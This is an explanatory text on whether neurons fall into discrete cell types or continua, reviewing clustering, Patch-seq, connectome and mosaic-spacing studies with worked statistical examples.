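Instead of forcing each intermediate cell into one group, Battaglia, Karagiannis and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond the frontiers of neuronal types*, let a cell belong to several groups at once. They reanalysed 200 neurons from the somatosensory (touch) cortex of young rats, using 43 features of each: its depth in the cortex, 32 electrical measurements and the presence or absence of 10 marker molecules. Their algorithm, fuzzy *c*-means, places a number of centres among the cells and gives cell $i$ a membership in group $\alpha$ of

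$$m_{i\alpha} = \frac{1}{\sum_{\lambda}\left(d_{i\alpha}/d_{i\lambda}\right)^{2/(\mu-1)}}$$

where $d_{i\alpha}$ is the distance from the cell to the centre of that group and the sum runs over all the groups. A cell's memberships add up to 1. The researcher sets the fuzziness $\mu$, which must be greater than 1. Suppose there are two groups and a cell lies twice as far from one centre as from the other. At $\mu = 2$ its memberships are 80 and 20 per cent. At 1.349, the value they settled on, they are 98 and 2 per cent, and a cell has to lie nearly midway before its membership is seriously divided.

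The fuzziness also controls the number of groups, much as the resolution parameter does in graph clustering. Above a fuzziness of 1.81, all the cells formed one group. As the researchers lowered it, the excitatory cells separated first, then the inhibitory cells marked by parvalbumin (Pvalb), then those marked by Vip, and finally those marked by Sst and by neuropeptide Y (Npy). The researchers called these groups archetypes. Some cells fitted none of them and went into a leftover group named "Unidentified Firing Objects".

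One cell had memberships of 31 per cent in the Sst archetype and 20 per cent each in the Pvalb and Npy archetypes, and it expressed the markers of all three. Eight cells were on the boundary between Sst and Npy. None were between Pvalb and Vip, or between the excitatory archetype and any of the four inhibitory ones. The broadest divisions therefore look clean in these data, but some finer divisions among inhibitory cells look blurred.

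Battaglia and colleagues classed 40 per cent of the cells as archetypal and 42 per cent as atypical, but those percentages are less informative than they seem. The team measured a cell's typicality as its largest cluster membership minus its second largest, and placed the cut-offs half a mean absolute deviation above and below the average. If typicality followed a bell curve, about 34 per cent of the cells would fall above the upper cut-off and as many below the lower one. Better evidence for the division is that typicality had two peaks, one for clear members and one for mixed cells. Seven of the algorithm's starting centres came from the researchers' own earlier classification of the same cells, so its agreement with that classification is weak confirmation.

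### Responses in the retina

A physiologist can also group neurons by what makes them fire. This has worked best for retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. In *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse* (2016), Baden, Berens and colleagues showed mouse retinas a standard set of stimuli, including moving bars and a "chirp", a full-field light that flickers at changing speed and strength. They clustered the responses and merged the finer clusters into reproducible groups. According to *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses*, this gave about 46 groups, 32 of ganglion cells and 14 of displaced amacrine cells, which sit in the same layer but do not send axons to the brain.

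Later studies have often used the 46 groups as a reference and trained a classifier to assign new cells to them, but such a classifier cannot discover a type missing from the reference. Studies that cluster cells from scratch get different totals. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* reports 50 clusters in recordings from the endings of ganglion cell axons in the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. It calls them "response types" because there was no evidence from anatomy, molecules or wiring that each was a cell type. *Functional cell types in the mouse superior colliculus* (2023) reports 24 clusters among the neurons of the colliculus itself.

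The number of clusters can vary even within a single study. *Functional integrity of visual coding following advanced photoreceptor degeneration*, which compared healthy mice with mice whose photoreceptors had degenerated, ran one clustering method 50 times and got between 19 and 25 retinal clusters. Results can also differ between retinas. In *Non-parametric Physiological Classification of Retinal Ganglion Cells in the Mouse Retina*, Jouty, Hilgen and colleagues (2018) recovered the major known types from about 1,000 cells in one retina but found substantial differences between preparations. An algorithm given cells from several retinas may therefore group some of them by retina rather than by type.

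All these studies have to decide which aspects of a response count. Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2002), in *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, looked for a way round this. Suppose that an experimenter shows a stimulus, sees one response and does not know which of two cells produced it. The researchers defined the distance between the cells as the average information, in bits, that the response gives about which cell it was:

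$$D(i,j) = \Big\langle H\big(\tfrac{1}{2}P_i + \tfrac{1}{2}P_j\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_j)\Big\rangle$$

Here $P_i$ gives the probability of each possible response of cell $i$ at one moment of the stimulus, and the brackets average over moments. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the response is. If one cell fires in a certain short window 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the window gives $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If both fire half the time, the window gives no information. One bit is enough to tell two cells apart reliably.

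Researchers recorded 21 ganglion cells together from a salamander retina during 100 repeats of a 20-second flicker, then grouped the cells by merging the most similar ones step by step. By the traditional criterion, 19 of the 21 belonged to one class, which responds quickly when light dims. The merging suggested at least five subclasses within that class, though without sharp boundaries.

The researchers then randomly split each cell's 100 repeats into two halves and clustered the 42 half-cells. Each half's nearest neighbour was the other half of the same cell. More than 80 per cent of the pairs of cells could be told apart after three spikes on average. They concluded that each cell is functionally unique. The cells could still belong to types, because cells of one type can differ slightly and enough repeats will reveal any consistent difference. Reliable differences between cells are therefore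 not enough to put them in separate types, or every cell would be its own type. The cells came from only one retina, so the researchers could not check whether the same subclasses would appear in a second animal.

### Responses in the cortex

Neurons in the visual cortex respond to complicated combinations of image features, which a few simple stimuli do not capture. A newer approach trains an artificial network to predict the neurons' responses to photographs, then clusters the numbers that the network learned for each neuron. Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017) designed such a network in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*. All the neurons share its early layers, which detect features everywhere in the image, but each neuron has its own map of locations and its own list of weights on the features. Two neurons that do the same thing in different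 parts of the visual field should have different maps and similar weights, so the weights form a vector that describes what a neuron does.

Researchers tested whether learned weights could be used to sort neurons into types by treating units from four feature maps of an image-recognition network as four known cell types, with 250 units each. The weights fell into clear clusters. But in real neurons from the primary visual cortex of mice, similar methods revealed denser and sparser regions and no well-separated groups. The weights also changed between training runs, so neurons grouped together in one run might be separated in the next.

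Perhaps the cortex has functional types and the networks fail to bring them out. To test this, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, added a bias towards clusters to the training itself. They first trained the network for a few rounds on prediction alone and placed $J$ cluster centres among the neurons' weight vectors. The program then computes $q_{ij}$, the probability that neuron $i$ belongs to cluster $j$, and derives from it a more confident target:

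$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^2/f_j}{\sum_{k} q_{ik}^2/f_k}, \qquad f_j = \sum_i q_{ij}$$

With two clusters of equal total membership, a neuron with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets targets of 0.94 and 0.06. Dividing by $f_j$ stops large clusters from dominating. The training loss becomes $L_{\text{model}} + \beta L_{\text{cluster}}$. The first term measures errors in predicting responses, the second measures the gap between the probabilities and their targets, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bias. Training therefore pulls each neuron towards its most probable cluster, unless this makes the predictions worse.

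An earlier version of this technique assumed that all clusters have the same fixed width. In a simulation with two well-separated groups, it moved both centres to the same point, which made every neuron equally likely to be in either cluster and reduced the penalty to zero. Nellen and colleagues avoided this by re-estimating the centre and width of each cluster during training.

They measured success by consistency, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The ARI measures how often two groupings of the same neurons agree on whether a pair belongs together, corrected for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than random. On ganglion cells from a marmoset, a small monkey, the method reached 0.96 and recovered the four known types almost perfectly, including one with only five cells. However, the type labels came from clustering the cells' light responses and firing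 patterns, so they were not an independent anatomical check.

The cortical data covered 54,569 excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the primary visual cortex of seven mice. Without the bias, consistency between training runs was low. Adding it roughly doubled the ARI without making the predictions worse. The researchers tried 5 to 60 clusters in steps of five, expecting the ARI to peak at the true number if there was one, and found no clear peak. When they made $\beta$ very large, the clusters looked cleaner in two-dimensional plots because the network was erasing real differences between neurons. The predictions worsened and the ARI stopped improving.

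They concluded that this part of the cortex probably has no discrete functional types, though the improvement in consistency suggested some local structure. The result is good evidence against a few well-separated groups, but the method requires the number of clusters in advance, and the marmoset result did not test whether consistency peaks at the right number when types do exist. The model's predictions correlated at only about 0.4 with the measured responses to new images, so the weights may have missed some of what distinguishes the neurons. The data also include no inhibitory cells or cells from deeper layers.

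Outside the visual system, researchers have reached opposite conclusions with a test that does not require clustering. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats that judged sounds and flashes. They described each neuron by a vector of its responses during the task, reduced the vectors to a few principal components and measured the angle between each neuron's vector and those of its nearest neighbours. If neurons fall into categories, many vectors point in nearly the same few directions, so these angles are small. They compared the angles with those between vectors drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution.

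Suppose 100 neurons have vectors that lie in a plane. If the directions are random, the angle between a vector and its nearest neighbour averages about 1.8 degrees. If the neurons form four groups of 25, each spread over only 10 degrees, the average drops to about 0.2 degrees. Raposo and colleagues found nearest-neighbour angles no smaller than expected by chance, and concluded that the neurons they recorded mix the task variables at random.

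Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, applied a version of the test to the orbitofrontal cortex of rats making decisions about odours and rewards. They gave the random vectors the same unequal spread as the data, because responses usually vary more along some components than others, and this crowds the vectors together even without categories. The angles between the real vectors were still smaller than chance, and clustering separated the neurons into groups that each matched a quantity in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Neurons that send axons to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, mostly carried one of these quantities.

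The two results need not conflict, because the brain areas and the tasks differed. *Functional Categories of Visuomotor Neurons in Macaque Frontal Eye Field* reports that a clustering method recovered the traditional categories of neurons in this area, which helps to direct gaze, and found further ones. The angle test also tests for randomness, and small angles can arise without categories. For example, if the vectors lay evenly along a curve in eight-dimensional space, each would have close neighbours, with no gaps along the curve. Hirokawa and colleagues' stronger evidence for categories is that a group of cells identified by their wiring shared a response.

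### Wiring

Researchers make a connectome, a map of the neurons and synapses in a piece of nervous tissue, by tracing cells through thousands of electron microscope images. In the fruit fly, they usually sort the neurons first by shape and position. A program called NBLAST aligns two neurons to a common template brain, cuts them into short segments and scores how closely the segments match in position and direction. *NBLAST* reports that the program assigned neurons that carry smell signals to 35 known types with 97.6 per cent accuracy, and that one comparison took about 2 milliseconds. Scores were less dependable for very small neurons.

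Neurons with nearly identical shapes can still connect to different partners, so researchers also compare wiring. They list how many synapses each neuron has with each type of partner, then measure the cosine of the angle between two neurons' lists. A neuron with 30, 10 and 0 synapses onto three types and one with 60, 20 and 0 have a cosine of 1, because the proportions are the same. The cosine between the first neuron and one with 0, 10 and 30 synapses is only 0.1. Because this method requires the partners to have types already, researchers start with groups based on shape and refine them in rounds, and an early mistake can spread.

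The two halves of a fly's brain are nearly mirror images, so most cell types should appear on both sides. A researcher can flip one half onto the other and check whether each proposed group on the left has a counterpart on the right with similar shapes and synaptic partners. This check needs only one brain, but both halves grew from the same genes in the same animal, so a grouping peculiar to that fly could pass.

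Finding the same cell types in another animal is a harder test of a classification. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared a connectome of one fly's whole brain with an earlier connectome of part of another fly's brain. They could match nearly all the neurons in the earlier map by shape, but could not reliably find about a third of the cell types proposed from it. Some differences that had seemed large enough to separate two types in one fly did not separate them in the other.

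They therefore proposed a new definition, in which a type is a group of cells that are each more similar to cells in a different brain than to any other cell in the same brain. They put neurons from both sides of the whole brain and from the earlier map into one tree, and looked for the smallest branches that contained cells from every hemisphere. Each salamander ganglion cell was distinctive because it was closest to its own other half, but a cell belongs to a type in this sense only if it has a close match in another animal. The whole-brain map now has 8,453 annotated types.

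Two flies are a small sample for deciding where one type ends and the next begins. If the cells of both flies were spread evenly along the same gradient, the tree would still contain small branches with cells from every hemisphere, and a researcher could mistake each branch for a type. Adding a third fly would probably move the boundaries between these branches.

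## Whether different measurements give the same types

Clustering algorithms divide even a smooth gradient of gene expression, shape or firing into groups, so neat clusters in one kind of measurement are weak evidence for cell types. Agreement between different kinds of measurement is less likely to arise by chance. If an algorithm groups cells by their RNA counts alone, random errors in the counts can create a false boundary, but they cannot make the cells on either side fire differently. A researcher can also test the difference in firing with an ordinary *P* value, because the algorithm did not use firing to define the groups.

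Two groups of cells can differ in average firing rate without being separate types. Suppose that cells lie evenly along a gradient of gene expression, and that their highest firing rate rises steadily along it from 50 to 150 spikes per second. An algorithm that cuts the gradient in the middle produces two groups whose highest rates average 75 and 125, so gene expression and firing seem to agree that there are two types. But the cells on either side of the cut all have highest rates of about 100. If there were two real types, the cells nearest the boundary would still have rates of about 75 on one side and 125 on the other. The two measurements therefore support a division if both change abruptly at the same place, and a gradient if both change gradually together.

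Errors that affect both measurements can also produce false agreement. For example, a damaged cell may fire abnormally and lose RNA, and an algorithm might wrongly group several such cells as a type.

In *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* (2021), Callaway, Dong and colleagues explicitly aimed to classify brain cells into types that were consistent across different kinds of measurement. They noted that the complicated relations between these kinds of measurement had long contributed to disputes over how to classify neurons. Many earlier studies had measured only one or two properties of each cell, so researchers often had to match types found in one set of cells to types found in another.

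### Three measurements from one cell

Patch-seq avoids this matching problem by measuring the electrical behaviour, shape and gene expression of the same neuron. In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (2020), Scala, Kobak and colleagues used living slices of mouse brain 0.3 millimetres thick. They injected current into one neuron at a time through a glass pipette and recorded its voltage, much as in the Allen Institute's earlier study of electrical types. The pipette also contained biocytin, a tracer that spreads through the cell's branches. They waited 5 to 20 minutes for it to fill an excitatory cell, and 20 to 50 minutes for an inhibitory one because they wanted to see its fine axon.

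They then applied gentle suction for a few minutes, until the cell body visibly shrank, and sequenced the RNA that came out. Afterward they fixed and stained the slice to make the biocytin visible, and traced the branches by hand under a microscope. Sucking out the whole nucleus can collapse the cell body and spoil the stain, and the suction may also disturb how the biocytin spreads.

Patch-seq is too slow to sample millions of cells. Its RNA counts are also noisier than those from separated cells, because the pipette picks up RNA from neighbouring cells and misses some of the target cell's RNA. Researchers therefore usually assign each cell to a t-type from a larger atlas instead of clustering the Patch-seq counts.

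### Gradients in the motor cortex

Scala and colleagues recorded more than 2,000 neurons, and 1,329 of them, from 266 mice, passed quality control. They compared each cell's gene expression with the average for each t-type in seven reference data sets, repeated the comparison 100 times with random selections of genes, and chose the t-type that matched best most often. This assigned a t-type to 1,227 neurons, 817 inhibitory and 410 excitatory, which covered 77 of the 90 t-types in the reference. They had also discarded four cells with excitatory gene expression but clearly inhibitory firing, shape or position, attributing the mismatch to stray RNA from neighbouring cells. They therefore used agreement between modalities to decide which cells to keep, though four cells are too few to affect the results.

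To test the subclasses, the researchers took each cell's ten nearest neighbours in electrical behaviour and predicted its subclass by majority vote. Most predictions were right. The exceptions involved two excitatory subclasses that overlapped heavily in electrical behaviour, even when the researchers repeated the recordings at body temperature. These were the intratelencephalic (IT) neurons, which send axons to other parts of the cortex and nearby regions, and the extratelencephalic (ET) neurons, which send them further, for example to the brainstem. Electrical behaviour separated the inhibitory subclasses better than shape did, and combining the two worked best.

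The researchers also built a statistical model to predict 17 electrical measurements from gene expression. It selected 25 genes, compressed their expression levels into five numbers and explained 38 per cent of the variance in held-out cells. A model restricted to the genes for ion channels, the proteins that let current through a neuron's membrane, explained almost as much, 33 per cent. The agreement between gene expression and firing therefore has a plausible physical cause.

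Within a subclass, the boundaries were much less clear. For 200 pairs of t-types from the same subclass, Scala and colleagues calculated the distance between their average gene expression and the distance between their average electrical behaviour. These distances had a correlation of 0.60, so t-types with similar gene expression also tended to have similar electrical behaviour.

This correlation does not rule out discrete types. Cats resemble lions more than they do horses in both genes and anatomy, yet all three are separate species. Assigning cells to the wrong t-type could also raise the correlation, because a misassigned cell usually ends up in a t-type with similar gene expression, which makes the average electrical properties of similar t-types more alike.

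Individual cells provide better evidence for a gradient. IT neurons are found from layer 2/3 of the cortex to layer 6, and their t-types are named after layers, but the depth of the cell body changed smoothly with gene expression. Layer 5 cells with gene expression close to that of the layer 2/3 types were at the top of layer 5, and those with expression closer to that of the layer 6 types were at the bottom. Across pairs of IT types, the difference in average depth correlated with the distance in gene expression (0.70), although this is based on only eight t-types.

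Electrical behaviour also varied in an orderly way within single t-types. One example is rebound, in which a neuron's voltage overshoots its resting level after a negative current ends. Rebound varied widely among Vip Mybpc1_2 cells, and those with little rebound lay next to the Vip Sncg type, whose cells also have little. Random variation within a uniform type would not explain why the low-rebound cells gather at that border. In layer 5, the axons of Pvalb cells ranged from small and shrub-like to wide or tall, with intermediate shapes.

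Some t-types were exceptions. Chandelier cells, inhibitory neurons that contact the axons of excitatory cells, formed an isolated group in gene expression and were uniform in shape and firing. A type called Sst Pvalb Calb2 lay between the Sst and Pvalb subclasses in gene expression, shape and firing.

Scala and colleagues concluded that the hierarchy of cortical types resembles a banana tree, with a few big leaves, more than an olive tree, with many small ones. Each leaf is a subclass, within which cells vary continuously. They acknowledged that noise in Patch-seq, or the cells' locations within the motor cortex, could account for some of this variation. Random noise blurs real gaps between types and so makes a continuum look more likely, but it wouldn't arrange the low-rebound cells along one border.

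### Joint types in the visual cortex

Allen Institute researchers had found 60 inhibitory types in the mouse visual cortex by gene expression but only 26 by shape and electrical behaviour. To resolve the difference, a parallel study from the institute, *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells* (Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), used Patch-seq to define types. It collected gene expression and electrical recordings from 4,270 inhibitory neurons and traced the shapes of 517 of them.

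The researchers assigned cells to t-types and, separately, clustered the 517 traced cells by shape and electrical behaviour into me-types. In a table of t-types against me-types, most cells lay near the diagonal, but one t-type seldom corresponded to exactly one me-type. The researchers then drew a graph with a node for each combination of t-type and me-type that contained cells. They linked nodes that shared a t-type or an me-type, and gave the link more weight if the nodes' cells were easily confused. A community detection algorithm divided this graph into 28 groups, called met-types, with 13 in the Sst subclass, five in Pvalb, two in Lamp5 and the rest in Vip and Sncg.

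This procedure favours discrete groups. Community detection returns groups even when cells vary along a gradient, as with the row of six cells. Cells that are hard to place strengthen the links between nodes, so nodes with a blurred boundary tend to merge, which makes the remaining boundaries look cleaner. Cells of the type Lamp5-MET-1, for instance, still vary gradually in gene expression, axon shape and the delay before the first spike.

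Gouwens and colleagues also filtered the cells. If a cell's gene expression fell between two t-types that had few intermediate cells in the atlas, they treated the ambiguity as a technical fault. They classed 415 of the 4,270 cells as inconsistent, and used only the 2,955 most consistent ones to compare t-types. Some of the excluded cells may have been genuine intermediates. The researchers recognised this risk and put the moderately consistent cells back when they defined the met-types, so they kept 503 of the 517.

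To see how well one modality predicts another, they trained classifiers to name a cell's type from its electrical behaviour, its shape or both.

| Label to predict | Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | Electrical | over 90% |
| t-type | Electrical | about 61% |
| t-type | Shape | about 40% |
| t-type | Both | 62% |
| Met-type | Both | about 78% |

An accuracy of 61 per cent is far better than guessing among dozens of t-types, but well below the accuracy for subclasses. Accuracy from shape may be lower partly because fewer cells were traced.

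The rise from 62 to 78 per cent is weaker support for the met-types than it seems. Gouwens and colleagues pointed out that the classifier had only 22 met-types to choose from, compared with 38 t-types. Merging neighbouring types also raises accuracy, even when they lie on a gradient with no gaps. Suppose a researcher cuts such a gradient into four equal types, A to D, and a classifier names each correctly 60 per cent of the time, with its errors split evenly between the neighbouring types. Merging A with B and C with D raises the accuracy to 90 per cent. Shape and electrical behaviour also helped to define the met-types, so predicting met-types from those same measurements is partly circular.

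Their results for axons are more convincing. Cells of the t-type Sst Calb2 Pdlim5 have their cell bodies scattered through layers 2 to 5 but reliably send their axons up to layer 1. Grouping separated cells by gene expression, with no information about shape, had put together cells that share a target. Location alone cannot explain the match, because the cell bodies are at different depths.

The two Patch-seq studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gouwens and colleagues tested whether pairs of t-types differ, and found that two separate statistical distributions fitted most pairs better than a single one. Scala and colleagues looked for gaps between t-types and usually found none. Both results can be right, because neighbouring parts of a gradient can differ on average without any gap between them. Gouwens and colleagues themselves described the variation among t-types as partly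 discrete and partly continuous.

### Distinct shapes with similar genes

Different kinds of measurement can also disagree outright. In the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, anatomists divide Pvalb neurons by where their axons end. Axo-axonic cells contact the start of other cells' axons, basket cells contact the region around the cell body, and bistratified cells contact dendrites further out. The three types fire at different points in a brain rhythm called theta, so the division matters for how the circuit works.

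Que, Lukacsovich and colleagues (2021), in *Transcriptional and morphological profiling of parvalbumin interneuron subpopulations in the mouse hippocampus*, recorded 224 parvalbumin interneurons, of which 67 had both a recognisable shape and usable RNA. They compared ten electrical measurements between shapes and found no significant difference. Gene expression varied mostly along a continuum that did not correspond to the shapes. A classifier based on gene expression distinguished Pvalb cells from a group of Sst cells with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but it identified bistratified cells with only 78.4 per cent accuracy and basket cells with 61.4 per cent. Since 40 of the 67 cells were basket cells, labelling every cell a basket cell would be right about 60 per cent of the time in a sample with the same proportions.

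The sample included only seven axo-axonic cells, and a larger one might reveal differences that this study missed. The genes that establish a cell's connections may also be active during development and no longer expressed in the adult. Que and colleagues found that mature Pvalb cells of every shape expressed much the same adhesion molecules, the surface proteins that help neurons find their partners. A classification based on adult gene expression could then miss a real difference in wiring. Chandelier cells, the cortical counterpart of axo-axonic cells, did have distinct gene expression in the motor cortex, so the same kind of anatomical type can be easy to identify by gene expression in one brain region and hard to identify in another.

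### Neurons of known identity

In the mouse cortex, nobody knows the true cell types in advance, so if two kinds of measurement disagree, the types may not be real or one of the measurements may be poor. Northcutt, Kick and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Molecular profiling of single neurons of known identity in two ganglia* by studying the crab *Cancer borealis*. Its stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles. Physiologists can identify the same types in every crab from the muscles they control, their firing patterns and their connections, so researchers can cluster these cells by gene expression and compare the clusters with these established identities.

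Northcutt's doctoral dissertation, *The Molecular Underpinnings of Neuronal Cell Identity in the Stomatogastric Ganglion* (2019), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recorded from neurons to identify them and then lifted them out with forceps, which is possible because the cell bodies are up to 0.15 millimetres wide. They measured the RNA of 65 genes in 124 neurons of 11 types, with ten types from the stomatogastric ganglion and one from the ganglion that controls the heart. They chose genes directly involved in how neurons work, including those for ion channels, receptors and the handling of transmitters, the chemicals that neurons release at synapses.

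They tried 107 combinations of clustering method and settings and compared each result with the true types using the Jaccard index. In its usual form, the index is the number of cell pairs that both groupings put together, divided by the number that at least one of them puts together. A perfect match scores 1. If an algorithm merges two types of ten cells each, for example, the true types contain 90 pairs and the merged cluster contains 190, so the index is 90/190, or 0.47.

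The best of the 107 combinations scored 0.636 and the next best 0.495. In the best grouping, eight clusters had strong statistical support and captured some of the known identities, but the cells of three other types did not separate reliably. Northcutt could recognise the best combination only because he already knew the cells' identities. A researcher with unidentified neurons would have to choose a method without knowing which was best, and most of the choices would have given a considerably worse result.

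The broadest division was clear in gene expression. Every neuron that uses acetylcholine as its transmitter expressed the genes for making and packaging it at high levels, and the neurons that use glutamate had the opposite pattern. Gene expression matched physiology better for transmitters than for individual types.

Gene expression and behaviour may give different types partly because different amounts of RNA can lead to the same behaviour. Northcutt cited earlier evidence that neurons with variable levels of ion channel RNA can produce the same output very reliably. Two cells of one type can therefore differ a good deal in gene expression, and clustering by expression may separate them or mix them with another type.

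The researchers concluded in the study's preprint, *Molecular Profiling to Infer Neuronal Cell Identity*, that gene expression identifies neurons most accurately when other information, such as physiology or shape, guides the analysis. Clustering without that guidance could misidentify cells or fail to separate two types. The test used only 65 genes, far fewer than the thousands in a mouse atlas, and only 10 to 15 cells of each type. To check that their choice of genes had not missed something, the researchers also sequenced all the RNA in about 40 neurons of four types, but this is a small sample too. A similar check with more types is possible in the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons fall into 118 classes by anatomy. *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* (2021) provides gene expression profiles for every type of neuron in the worm.

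### How far down the tree to go

These studies suggest starting at the top of a hierarchy of types and following each branch down only as far as separate measurements change abruptly at the same boundary and few cells fall between the groups. For inhibitory neurons in the mouse cortex, that level is usually the subclass. The finer t-type label still helps to predict a cell's depth and firing, but a cell from a neighboring t-type may be nearly as good a guide.

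The finest level at which different measurements agree varies from branch to branch. Chandelier cells qualify as a type well below the level of the subclass. IT and ET neurons belong to separate subclasses but have much the same electrical behaviour, and the main anatomical difference between them is where their axons go, which a slice of tissue does not preserve. Researchers therefore need to name the measurements that agree as well as the level at which they agree. A division that one measurement fails to confirm may still be real. The crab neuron types, for example, are distinct in physiology, yet clustering by gene expression confused some of them.

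## Whether neurons form discrete types or a continuum

In the mouse motor cortex, gene expression, firing and depth can vary gradually together from one fine type to the next within a subclass of neurons. Some neuroscientists expect better measurements to reveal gaps between the fine types. Others think that many neighbouring types are parts of a single continuum, and that researchers choose where to divide it.

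### Gaps and noise

We can treat each neuron as a point in a space whose axes are its measured properties, such as the expression levels of its genes. Two groups of neurons are discrete if every path between them crosses a region where points are sparser than in either group, and they belong to a continuum if some path stays well populated throughout. Biologists who look for discrete types borrow this standard from the classification of species, where gaps in variation mark the boundaries between species.

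Even discrete types can have many cells with intermediate gene levels. Suppose that two equally common types differ in one gene. Within each type the gene's level follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 3 apart. The combined density of cells has a peak near each average, but halfway between the averages, cells are still 64 per cent as common as at the peaks.

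Two equally common types whose measurements follow bell curves with the same spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart. A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its average and upwards beyond that. Halfway between the averages, the slopes of the two curves cancel, so their sum is level there. If that point is more than one standard deviation from each average, both curves bend upwards and the sum has a dip, but if it is closer, both bend downwards and the sum has a peak.

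Now suppose the measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The squares of independent standard deviations add, so the standard deviation of each type rises to $\sqrt{1^2+1.5^2} = 1.80$. The averages are still 3 apart, but that is now only 1.66 standard deviations. The measured density has a single peak midway between the two averages, so the cells look like a continuum even though they are as discrete as before.

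| Two types with averages 3 apart | Spread of each type | Separation in standard deviations | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True levels | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured with an error of 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1 |
| Sum of two genes, each with an error of 1.5 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 2 |
| True levels, one type five times as common | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The third row shows a limit on how much noise can explain. If a second gene differs between the types in the same way and has its own independent errors, adding the two genes' expression levels doubles the distance between the averages but raises the spread by a factor of only 1.41, so the gap reappears. Independent noise is therefore unlikely to hide types that differ in dozens of well-measured genes, though it can easily hide types that differ in a few weakly expressed ones. Faults that disturb many genes at once, such as damage to a cell, do not average out.

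In the last row, the measurement is sound, but the rare type appears only as a shoulder on the common type's peak. A researcher who samples both ends of a gradient but loses the cells in the middle, perhaps because they die when the tissue is broken up, will also see a false gap between two groups.

### Spacing between cells of one type

The retina provides the best evidence for discrete types. Mice have 15 types of bipolar cell, which pass signals from the photoreceptors towards the ganglion cells. Yuste and colleagues report that clusters based on gene expression almost perfectly match both the types found by imaging the cells' activity and those found by electron microscopy.

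Retinal cells of the same type are also spaced apart, in a pattern called a mosaic. Cells of different types are positioned more or less independently, so a ganglion cell's nearest neighbour is almost always of another type. Li and colleagues say the presumed purpose is even coverage, so that every type serves every part of the visual field. Even spacing is therefore a separate check on groups that an algorithm found from gene expression alone.

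Kozlowski, Hadyniak and Kay (2024), in *Retinal neurons establish mosaic patterning by excluding homotypic somata*, traced how two types of starburst amacrine cell achieve this spacing in mice. During part of development, each starburst cell's dendrites touch the bodies of neighbouring starburst cells and keep them from settling within its territory. This depends on the cell-surface molecule MEGF10. In this case the cells themselves distinguish their own type from others.

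Wang, Koch and Sümbül (2024), in *Spatial transcriptomic data reveals pure cell types via the mosaic hypothesis*, looked for the same pattern in the mouse cortex. They used published maps in which researchers had imaged the RNA of cells in thin brain slices and matched each cell to a cluster from an atlas. To describe the spacing, they used the Strauss process, a statistical model in which each pair of cells closer than a set distance makes an arrangement less probable. They then compared the real positions with simulated ones using the L-function:

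$$L(r) = \sqrt{\frac{K(r)}{\pi}}$$

$K(r)$ is the average number of other cells of the same cluster within a distance $r$ of a cell, divided by the number of such cells per unit area. If cells are scattered at random, $K(r)$ equals the area of the circle, $\pi r^2$, and $L(r) = r$. A lower value means the cells avoid one another. With 100 cells per square millimetre, a random scatter would give an average of 0.79 neighbours within 50 micrometres. If the real average is 0.4, $L$ is about 36 micrometres instead of 50.

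In all the inhibitory clusters that Wang and colleagues tested, and in most of the excitatory ones, cells avoided others from the same cluster. The avoidance disappeared when they pooled clusters into supertypes and subclasses. They proposed testing for this avoidance as a possible gold standard for deciding whether a putative type is pure.

Pooling would weaken the effect even if the cells within each of the finest clusters were perfectly spaced. If the cells of each cluster never come within 50 micrometres of one another but are placed independently of all other clusters, a pool of two equally common clusters has half as many close neighbours as chance predicts. A pool of ten has 90 per cent as many, which is hard to tell from a random scatter. The disappearance of the effect with pooling also helps to rule out the explanation that cells are spaced only because solid cell bodies cannot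 occupy the same place, since this would keep cells apart whatever their cluster.

A slice flattens three dimensions into two, so a cell lying above another can appear to overlap it. The software can also draw a cell's outline wrongly or assign the cell to the wrong cluster. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only clusters that were common enough and contained enough confidently labelled cells, and "all" refers to those clusters.

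Clusters whose cells are evenly spaced could still come from a continuum. If neurons repelled each other more strongly the more similar their gene expression was, and gene expression varied without gaps, the cells in any narrow slice of the continuum would keep apart, but most cells in a broad slice would be too different to do so. An algorithm could then cut narrow slices anywhere, and they would all pass the test. The cortical result is good evidence that the clusters reflect something real in the tissue, but weaker evidence for gaps between them. A more direct test would be to plot the avoidance between pairs of cells against the difference in their gene expression and look for a sudden drop.

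NeuroBriefs' *Brain Cell Types Might Be Real After All* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes a 2025 *Cell Reports* study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues as finding that the mouse visual cortex has mosaic spacing, in which cells of the same type are spaced apart. The post suggests that the apparent continuity of gene expression may be technical noise. Spacing is a less independent check on noisy gene measurements than the post assumes, because the noise also puts cells in the wrong clusters. A mislabelled cell need not be spaced apart from the others in its cluster, so noise weakens the measured spacing, much as pooling different types does.

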